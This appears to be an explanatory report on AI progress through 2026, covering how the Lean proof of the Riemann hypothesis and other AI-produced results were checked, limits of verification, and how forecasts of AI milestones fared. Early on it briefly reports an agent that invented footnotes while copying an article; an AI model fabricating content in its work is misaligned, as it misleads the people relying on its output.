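| Tracing the curve seeds | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Designing a protein that attaches to a target | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Writing a research article | No | Sometimes | Partly | Partly |
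| Tidying an unfamiliar home | Partly | Yes | Very little | Mostly |

How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI, a pattern called Moravec's paradox. In February, a researcher at Epoch AI asked agents to copy a finished article from Google Docs into a publishing site. One agent couldn't select all the text, and another invented the footnotes. The researcher also cites an estimate that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a screen and clicking than for METR's main tasks. These agents are now out of date, but they learned things in a different order than people do.

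### Is intelligence still what AI lacks?

Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the AI data company Scale AI, thinks intelligence is no longer the main obstacle, according to Business Today. In his account, an OpenAI model began to do extremely well in December 2024 on a teenagers' mathematics contest whose hardest questions take more raw intellect than everyday programming or business. It still couldn't do those jobs well, because it lacked specialist knowledge and the ability to act over many steps. Over the next two years researchers largely closed these gaps, and AI became very good at programming. AI has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Wang considers harder than the hardest intellectual problems in nearly every other field. He says this leaves "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". By plumbing he presumably means connecting models to the data and tools they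 need.

The history of programming supports Wang, but computers can check much of the work in programming. Researchers may not be able to close the gaps the same way in fields where no test can separate good answers from bad ones. Wang also treats difficulty as a single scale, with the Riemann hypothesis at the top and office work far below it. Moravec's paradox is a reason to doubt that such a scale exists for machines.

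Naam thinks benchmarks have misled people in this way, because they favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark and leave out the messiness of real work. Epoch AI's researcher similarly compares benchmark designers to someone who searches only under a streetlight. On this view, AI could keep solving famous problems for some time without becoming a reliable analyst or manager. Epoch AI's results partly support both sides. The failures of judgement don't fit neatly into Wang's list, but Anthropic's 17-point gain suggests they may not last.

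To find out who is right, researchers could give a model the same long project twice, first with the important facts scattered among thousands of files and then with those facts in a short briefing. If the model did nearly as well as an expert once it had the briefing, the main problem would be access to information, as Wang's argument implies. If it still drew poor conclusions, the problem would be its judgement. Epoch AI gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style, and the model still produced a cluttered chart. This early result suggests that judgement is the problem, but it is only one chart from a model that Anthropic has already replaced.

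Comparing successive models would also help. If ability carries over, the models that improve most at mathematics and code should also improve at work that people grade by hand, even where developers have not trained them for it. Fable 5.2's gains in robotics fit this prediction, but GPT-6.2 Astra's unchanged score at Epoch AI does not.

To compare AI with human experts in science, researchers could give both the same laboratory budget and let each choose its experiments. If AI's choices led to more discoveries per experiment, the main limit on AI would be how many experiments laboratories can run. If they led to fewer, faster laboratories would not be enough to put AI ahead.

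## How people can check answers they could not have found

When an AI system gives an answer to a problem that no one else has solved, there is no known answer to compare it with. People can still often tell whether it is right, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

To split 8,051 into two smaller factors, a person could divide it by 2, 3, 5 and each later prime until one goes in exactly, which happens on the 23rd attempt, at 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes only one multiplication. The gap between finding and checking grows quickly with the size of the number. Multiplying two 20-digit primes takes a few hundred small steps by the school method, but recovering them from their product by trial division could take about 2 × 10¹⁸ divisions. Faster ways of factoring exist, but on ordinary computers all the known ones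 still slow down much more than multiplication does as the numbers get longer.

A number's factors are easy to check because anyone can multiply them together. Anyone can also add up the length of a route through 50 cities, but that doesn't show that the route is the shortest. The solver would have to supply a proof of that too, and proofs that rule out every alternative can be enormous. One about Pythagorean triples takes up 200 terabytes. There is no similar calculation for checking a business plan, and judging one may take nearly as much skill as writing it.

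A computer can check a formal proof mechanically. Finding one is harder. *The Mathematician at the Wall* explains that no program can decide for every statement whether a proof exists, except in restricted subjects such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. There is also no general way to tell how close a search is to succeeding. So a proof that nobody could have found in a lifetime may take a computer only minutes to check, if someone has written it in a form the computer can read.

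### Checking the Riemann proof

Alpöge and Claude found the proof, and Alpöge released it as Lean code, without an ordinary paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Mathematicians also had to rule out problems that the kernel alone might miss.

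| Check | Problem it would catch |
|---|---|
| Rebuild every file and run the kernel | A step that doesn't follow |
| Run checkers written separately from Lean's | A bug in Lean's kernel |
| Check an exported copy that can't run code | Code that interferes with the checking |
| List the axioms used | A hidden assumption |
| Compare the theorem with the standard statement | A proof of something easier |

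Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his checks, in which every file compiled. Two separately written checkers accepted the proof, nanoda in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. A third, lean4lean, hit a limit on computing steps in five files but accepted them once Sutherland raised it. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so it didn't assume the hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

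This would not help if the code proved the wrong theorem, but mathematicians had already stated the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe how they added it to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems. Their statement is the usual one, except that it also excludes the input 1. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value at every input, so Mathlib has to assign a value there.

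Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's. Loeffler and Stoll had published the Mathlib version more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. They had also used the library to prove a classic theorem about primes, which would have been difficult if its definitions were badly wrong. Sutherland also tested whether the new proof could be used to derive statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

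On 21 November, the day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in a joint statement that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". iXBT.com's *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that some extra checks, including one of the full exported copy by Lean's own kernel, were still running on 22 November, but that the finished ones had found no errors. Techno-Science reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and also found no errors.

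The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet awarded its $1 million prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

### What a formal proof leaves to people

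A formal proof guarantees that a particular statement follows from particular axioms, but people still have to check that the statement and the axioms are the right ones. The axioms are easier to check. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a file can add its own axioms or skip a step with the command "sorry", but a standard command lists everything a theorem assumes.

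The statement is harder to check because someone has to read it and know what it ought to mean. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both numbers are declared as natural numbers, which can't be negative. The equation *n* − 5 = 0 then has six solutions, from 0 to 5, instead of one. A proof that relied on this might pass every automatic check and still be useless to someone who meant ordinary subtraction.

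Even a correct formal proof may not match the paper published with it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result with the paper and found that they contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. But if the arguments differ, the code doesn't show that the one in the paper is right, and people would read the paper to learn why the result is true.

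A formal proof may also cover less than people assume. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a bug in a system for proving that a computer program ran correctly. The system's makers had announced a project to verify its core components in Lean, but the proofs established security properties for only some parts of it. Someone told only that the system was "formally verified" could easily have thought the proofs covered more.

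### The October release

Until recently, mathematicians rarely wrote formal proofs because it took so long. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* quotes an estimate that formalising a one-page textbook proof takes several days or even weeks. In 2020, according to the same article, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked for a computer check of one of his proofs because nobody else knew the area well enough to be sure it was right, and specialists needed half a year to confirm it. OpenAI formalised and verified its Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

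OpenAI nevertheless published most of its October results without a full formal proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had one. An earlier count listed 127 formally proved problems, which would be 34% of the 372 groups of results, and an OpenAI representative said that about half had appeared without full verification. These sources may be counting different things, and OpenAI has kept adding formal proofs, but the share with full formal proofs was probably between a third and a half at first. For some results, OpenAI had formalised only some of the intermediate steps; *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, lists one example.

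The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct claims or clarify assumptions. Those 17 are 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but they include only the problems OpenAI found and fixed quickly. Sutherland expected most of the results to be right or fixable, and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

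AI can help look for such errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how OSVerify, an AI referee, examined eleven of OpenAI's preprints on major problems. It found a significant mistake in every one, and experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed. The main conclusions all survived revision, so a faulty proof often reflects careless writing rather than a false theorem. But all eleven might have survived even if as many as a quarter of such results were beyond repair.

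When an AI referee finds no errors, that doesn't prove much either. In another case, OSVerify found an error in a proof, GPT-6 Pro repaired it, and three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found a second error that broke the proof. Similar models may miss the same mistakes, so three reviews by them can be much weaker evidence than three independent reviews.

The safest policy is to wait until a proof has been checked before announcing it. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), when Buckmaster announced his and Alpöge's results on fluid equations in September, he held one back because its Lean check hadn't finished. OpenAI did the same with its next big result.

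### The Yang–Mills committee

Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations that physicists use to describe forces between particles. One of the Millennium Prize problems is to prove that the theory is well defined in four dimensions and that its lightest particle has a mass above zero (the "mass gap"). OpenAI's model produced a proof of the first part on 9 September. The company finished the formal version on 16 October and announced the result ten days later.

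OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five outside physicists led by David Gross. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem, and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. There was also a 1,147-page version in ordinary language, which the physicists said they "do not claim to fully understand". They mostly confirmed that the code stated the right problem, and relied on the computer to check the proof.

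Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that this statement isn't what the prize problem requires. One can sometimes prove that a theory exists by showing that a series of better and better approximations must have at least one limit, without learning much about the limit. The official description excludes such a proof unless it also establishes further properties, and Woit says that OpenAI's proof doesn't establish enough of them. The committee disagreed. It is less likely to have overlooked the exclusion because one of its members, Arthur Jaffe, wrote the description with Edward Witten. But a proof checker can't settle what the prize problem requires.

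The committee kept the long manuscript private until late November, which made it harder for others to judge. The manuscript also covers theories with matter particles. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit calls the committee's assessments of those parts highly incomplete, so those results deserve less confidence than the main one.

The proof of existence builds on work from the 1980s by Tadeusz Balaban, and Witten thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the proof was within human ability but out of practical reach for the few people working on it.

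### Knowing that something is true without knowing why

For most of history, mathematicians could confirm a proof only by following it, so whoever checked it also learned why the theorem was true. Now they can know that the Riemann hypothesis is true before anyone can explain it well. Alpöge admitted that he did not understand parts of his own proof, and later admitted that the code was "full of garbage". Brian Conrad told The New York Times that releasing a proof in that state was "frankly completely outrageous".

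Many mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, so they cared more about the explanation than the answer. "We really wanted to know why it was true," said James Maynard, according to Hindustan Times. The number theorist Frank Calegari also wanted an explanation but defended Alpöge, comparing him to someone who finds the right book in a library that holds every possible book. Calegari thought mathematicians could now start working to understand the proof.

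Mathematicians were already arguing about this before the Riemann proof. On 11 September, after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, a group of Fields medallists published an open letter, reproduced in Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They argued that solving problems is only a means to understanding, and that companies racing to produce answers could damage the slow process by which mathematicians simplify ideas, connect them and teach them to students.

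Twenty-five medallists originally signed the letter, and Tao's copy lists 25 names. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* gives 24, Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* gives 27, and news.at's *Mathematik und KI* gives 28. The higher counts probably include medallists who signed later, since the letter was open to further signatures. More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September.

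Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding has practical value. People who lack it often don't know which question to ask, so correct answers may not help them much. He points to Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture. Whether or not it is valid, other mathematicians have not managed to understand it, and it has had little influence. Cohn thinks current AI is much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions.

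Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the letter but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he explains that some mathematicians, himself included, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a way of doing so. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully digested, and that some human proofs run to thousands of pages. M. Levent Doğan, the other respondent, questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay poor at the rest of mathematics.

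There is already some evidence that shorter explanations will follow and that AI can help write them. Within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into readable documents. Rubinstein has published a draft guide to the methods in the Riemann proof, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Alpöge expects most of his argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler proof. People have also learned from AI in chess, where grandmasters picked up some of AlphaZero's concepts from examples.

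But a shorter proof isn't always a clearer one. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people cut the Riemann proof to 76,000 lines by "golfing", or making code as short as possible, often at the expense of readability. As of early December, no journal had published a full account for human readers. Explanations will probably follow for most of the new results, but the four-colour theorem still has no short one, and some theorems may be true only for long and complicated reasons.

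A good test of whether people understand a proof is whether they can use its ideas elsewhere. *What the Machine Invented* tries to extract reusable methods from the October manuscripts, and separates new devices from combinations of known ones. One new device, from a proof about how many extra electrons an atom can hold, is to treat the electrons as if someone had made blurry observations of their positions. If mathematicians can use this device to solve a different problem without AI, they will have learned something from the proof that a Lean check couldn't teach them.

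### Where no program can check the answer

Some answers outside mathematics can also be checked directly. Once Claude recovered the starting values behind the elliptic-curve seeds, anyone could run the same random number generator with those values and compare its output with the published seeds. Most answers in medicine, engineering or business have no such test, so people rely on experiments, predictions or the past record of whatever produced the answer.

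An experiment can show that something works under the conditions tested. In OpenAI's laboratory tests, 35 of its designed proteins attached to their targets, which people could see without understanding the designs. The tests didn't show that any of the proteins would be a safe medicine. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial in which 3,000 people take it has about a 26% chance of including any such case. However quickly AI designs a drug, it takes many patients to find rare harms and years to find delayed ones.

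Predictions are most convincing when nobody could have known the answers in advance. Biologists came to trust AlphaFold partly because it predicted structures that laboratories had not yet released. Physicists relied on Yang–Mills theory for decades without a proof that it was well defined, because its predictions matched experiments extremely well. But such success supports a method only for cases like those tested. AlphaFold, for example, is less reliable for proteins that change shape.

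In some fields neither proof nor experiment is available. Physicists interviewed for HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* say this is true of quantum gravity, the attempt to reconcile quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity. Researchers haven't agreed on a statement that a proof could settle, and a direct test would need energies far higher than experiments can reach. If an AI system proposed the correct theory, people might have no way to tell it from several wrong ones.

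A track record is the weakest of these checks, but it may be the only one available when a question needs an answer now. If people have checked 300 of a system's answers and found them all correct, they can be about 95% confident that its error rate on similar questions is below 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row. They also need some other way to check those answers, so the record will mostly cover problems that people can solve or test.

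The hardest problems may not resemble those in an AI system's track record. The Go program KataGo had an excellent record against people in normal games, but it lost almost every game to an opponent that played in a way it had never encountered. Similarly, an AI system that has always been right about questions people can check could fail on the first one they can't, and people could not predict the failure from its record.

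## Forecasts of when AI would pass people, and how they fared

Thousands of people have predicted when AI would reach particular milestones, and by December 2026 it had reached enough of them to compare the predictions with the outcomes. Most of the recent forecasts of what AI would be able to do predicted dates that were too late, some by decades. Forecasts of how quickly it would change jobs and the economy have more often been too fast.

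### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four large surveys of AI researchers, which she describes in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In her best-known question, she asks when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the median answers.

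| Survey | Even chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected wait fell by 27 years in eight years. The 2024 answer is close to that of a smaller survey from 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which gave a 50% chance by 2040 to 2050. However, its forecast was for machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person, which is a lower standard.

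The answers depend heavily on the wording. When Grace asked in 2024 about automating every occupation instead of every task, the median year was 2098, 56 years later than the median for tasks. Machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job too, so the two answers are inconsistent, and Grace and her co-authors aren't sure why they differ so much. A single median also doesn't show how uncertain the forecasts are. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests summarising the researchers' view of full automation as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

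For the 2024 survey, Grace's team wrote to 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses were usable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field. But researchers at the leading AI companies, who see the best models first, publish less than they used to and are probably underrepresented. These two biases would push the forecast dates in opposite directions.

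In a 2016 survey, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the predictions with what had happened by the time ChatGPT was writing school essays, and judged the predictions "just right" overall.

The 2024 survey's forecasts were much less accurate for mathematics. The median researcher did not expect AI to solve an open problem of Millennium Prize rank until about 2054, but AI solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026. Taken literally, the median answers also put this milestone twelve years after machines would be better than people at everything.

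### Panels and prediction sites

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys more than 330 computer scientists, economists and other specialists, as well as 60 superforecasters (*A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

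The outcome doesn't strictly contradict that forecast, but if the chance had been the same every year, 60% over 15 years would have meant only about 6% for 2026.

Amateur forecasters expected a similar wait. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) shows a median of December 2035, but only 17 people had answered, and the question also requires the solution to be published in a journal. In another Metaculus question, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* by clearthis and Caracoa, 73 people gave a 1% chance of a solution before July 2025, and no AI had solved one by then.

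The most embarrassing miss was a forecast about the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, as saying that one week before Alpöge announced his proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

Some people did expect rapid progress. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon solve important open problems. The AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Elon Musk said in January 2026 that mathematics would be "extremely trivial for AI", according to The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026). Musk was right about the direction, but his prediction is hard to score because it had no date or test.

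### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is on the LEAP panel, made the broadest comparison so far in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd says that someone who expected the leaders' predictions for the next six months to come true in six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

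He also judged his own forecasts harshly. Three of his formal forecasts fell within the ranges he had given, and two were much too slow. He had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium-type problem by December 2027.

*AI 2027* has been more accurate than most forecasts. In this scenario, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median dates were later. Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Although the scenario was unusually aggressive, its revenue forecast was too low.

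Forecasts that covered only 2025 were quite accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* adds that the same forecasters underestimated revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI.

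| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Millennium-type problem solved around 2054 | September 2026 |
| Metaculus users | Millennium problem solved around December 2035 | September 2026 |
| Forecasters cited by Yudkowsky | Riemann hypothesis proved around 2035 | November 2026 |
| Todd, 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September |
| Most LEAP forecasters | 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April |
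| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Survey scored by Epoch AI | 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |

The misses are correlated. A forecaster who failed to expect the faster progress that began in 2024 would have forecast too low on FrontierMath, time horizons and revenue. So the table is strong evidence that people underestimated progress in this period, but weaker evidence that they always will.

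### How Cotra's forecast went out of date in a month

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted on 14 January 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. She gave a range of 15 to 40 hours, which left a 20% chance on either side. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she raised this a little in case the recent, faster trend continued. Five hours in late November 2025 would grow to about 18 hours in thirteen months if it doubled every seven months, and to about 48 if it doubled every four. Her forecast was much closer to the slow trend than to the fast one.

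Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours in February. At least some of the time, it also solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra then guessed the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. METR can't reliably measure horizons that long, so neither forecast will get a precise score, but the first was clearly too cautious.

Her other forecast was a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2026. Several forecasters had told her this was rather high. After February she thought it was about right, because she no longer saw "any solid trend we can extrapolate to say it won't happen soon". METR's November report found that AI still mostly assisted people.

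### Why so many forecasts were too slow

Like Cotra, Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the faster and slower trends, because in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster one would last. That was a sensible way to handle uncertainty, and it would have worked well if progress had slowed again.

He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. At low scores, going from 2% to 4% can be as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects another two points each year will think a benchmark is decades from saturation when it may be only a few years away.

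Trends are even less helpful for tasks at which AI still fails completely. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that people tend to imagine future AI as a better version of whatever exists at the time. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could write rules for. A few years later, others described AI as a "prediction machine". Erdil also reproduces a 2016 list of what AI could and couldn't do, which omits programming, mathematics and answering questions.

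Erdil suggests starting from what the human brain needs to do a task. He assumes that discovering algorithms as good as the brain's could take anywhere from the computing people have already used, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, to 10⁴⁵, a limit based on evolution. If total computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those fifteen powers of ten, so the chance of discovering such algorithms by then is about 20%. He halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, but then says the true chance should be significantly higher.

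This method at least allows for abilities that AI doesn't have yet. But the range is so wide, and the assumption that each power of ten is equally likely is so arbitrary, that it is little use for forecasting any particular year. It wouldn't have predicted that AI would solve Navier–Stokes in 2026 either.

**Hard problems as tests of general intelligence.** Many people thought that AI would need something close to general human intelligence before it could solve a famous open problem. According to Yudkowsky, the Riemann hypothesis is the mathematical result people most clearly named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Todd also expected a larger gap between answering difficult questions with known answers and solving problems that require new ideas.

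AI proved the Riemann hypothesis while it was still failing at ordinary office projects. If the proof had required general intelligence, we would expect it to have arrived at about the same time as machines that could do everything else. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* considers the possibility that this kind of ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Anyone who still treats the Riemann hypothesis as a test of general intelligence will now expect AI to be good at everything very soon, so the mistake also affects future forecasts.

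AI companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so forecasters outside the companies can't see everything AI can do. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results on 1 August, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quoted Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that there were "no Millennium Prize problems (yet)" and that the company hadn't spent much on each problem. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem, according to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem*. Anyone who judged AI by the models on sale that summer would have missed both the new model and how much effort OpenAI was about to put in.

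Released models can have *unelicited abilities*, things they can already do but that nobody has yet asked them to do in the right way. After OpenAI announced that non-sofic groups exist, people found that two publicly available models could prove it in an ordinary chat. Daniel Litt had allowed for something like this in January, when he judged AI to be at contest level but said that people could get better results from existing models "with some work". Alberto (2026), who quotes him in *The Month AI Conquered Math*, considers the contest-level judgement obsolete by May.

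Hidden models and abilities can explain errors of months, or perhaps a year or two, but not why researchers in 2024 were wrong by 28 years.

People were also overconfident. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked visitors to his website for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On a question about how AI would rank in a programming contest, many of the ranges were so narrow and far apart that at most half of them could be right. Some of these people overestimated AI and others underestimated it.

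### Where forecasts have been too fast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that within five years computers would read medical scans well enough to make radiologists unnecessary. Ten years later the profession is still growing. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion article against heavy regulation, quotes an interview in which he gave two reasons for his mistake.

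Hinton hadn't expected cheaper scans to increase demand. If AI halves the time a radiologist spends on each scan and hospitals order twice as many scans, they need as many radiologists as before. He had also based his idea of the job on one former student, who only interpreted scans and never talked to people. Regulators have since approved around a hundred AI systems that interpret scans, so Hinton was wrong more about the job than about what AI would learn to do.

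In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania thinks the people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, which makes it more puzzling that the growth and job losses many of them expected haven't appeared. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effects on GDP or employment so far, but notes that most forecasters got this right.

Economists' forecasts for the next few years are modest. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investment newsletter, describes a 2026 survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. They expected moderate AI progress to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual economic growth over five years. Even with rapid progress, only people from the AI industry expected growth above 4% a year.

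These forecasts could be too low for the same reason as the ones about mathematics. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 0.7% to economic output in ten years. He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that companies would find it worth automating 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Erdil thinks the estimate is reasonable for AI slightly better than what existed at the time, but leaves out everything AI would learn to do later. Eight of the ten years are still to come, so it is too early to say which of them is right.

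### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project, whose researchers wrote *AI 2027*, has changed its forecast dates several times. At the end of 2025 it moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. In February 2026 it estimated that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

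Then the forecasts moved earlier again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an Automated Coder would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes, but began to rely less on time horizons because nobody knows what horizon would be long enough to replace programmers.

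The largest change in the forecasts of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In August, the forecasters' most aggressive model had put the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November at less than 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The term means a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

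The group used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement adds less support than it would if they were independent. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is also uncertain. If overall progress was 1.3 times as fast, the low end of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI made progress only about 1.2 times as fast, not the 1.7 times that the group used. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that METR's report, without the evidence Anthropic removed, "is missing too much".

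In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that the dates should be earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are treating a real possibility as the expected outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives Scott Alexander's more cautious forecast for AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*.

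Other forecasts cover only one skill. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In Wilson's latest results, the two were statistically tied, so that date looks realistic, though AI may pass them slightly sooner.

| Forecaster | Kind of work | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI research | Replaces the best human researchers | Likely in 2027 |
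| Mowshowitz | AI research | The same | Less than 50% in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | All office work | Better than top experts | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Astral Codex Ten | Office work | Able to do 90% of jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 |
| Metaculus | Forecasting | Better than professionals | Mid-2027 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every task, including physical ones | Better and cheaper than people | 50% by 2042 |

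Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the forecasts are about different milestones. AI could replace the researchers at one company in 2027 and still be unable to repair a roof or run a hospital ward. The researchers surveyed in 2024 also answered before the advances of the past two years, so they would probably give an earlier date now.

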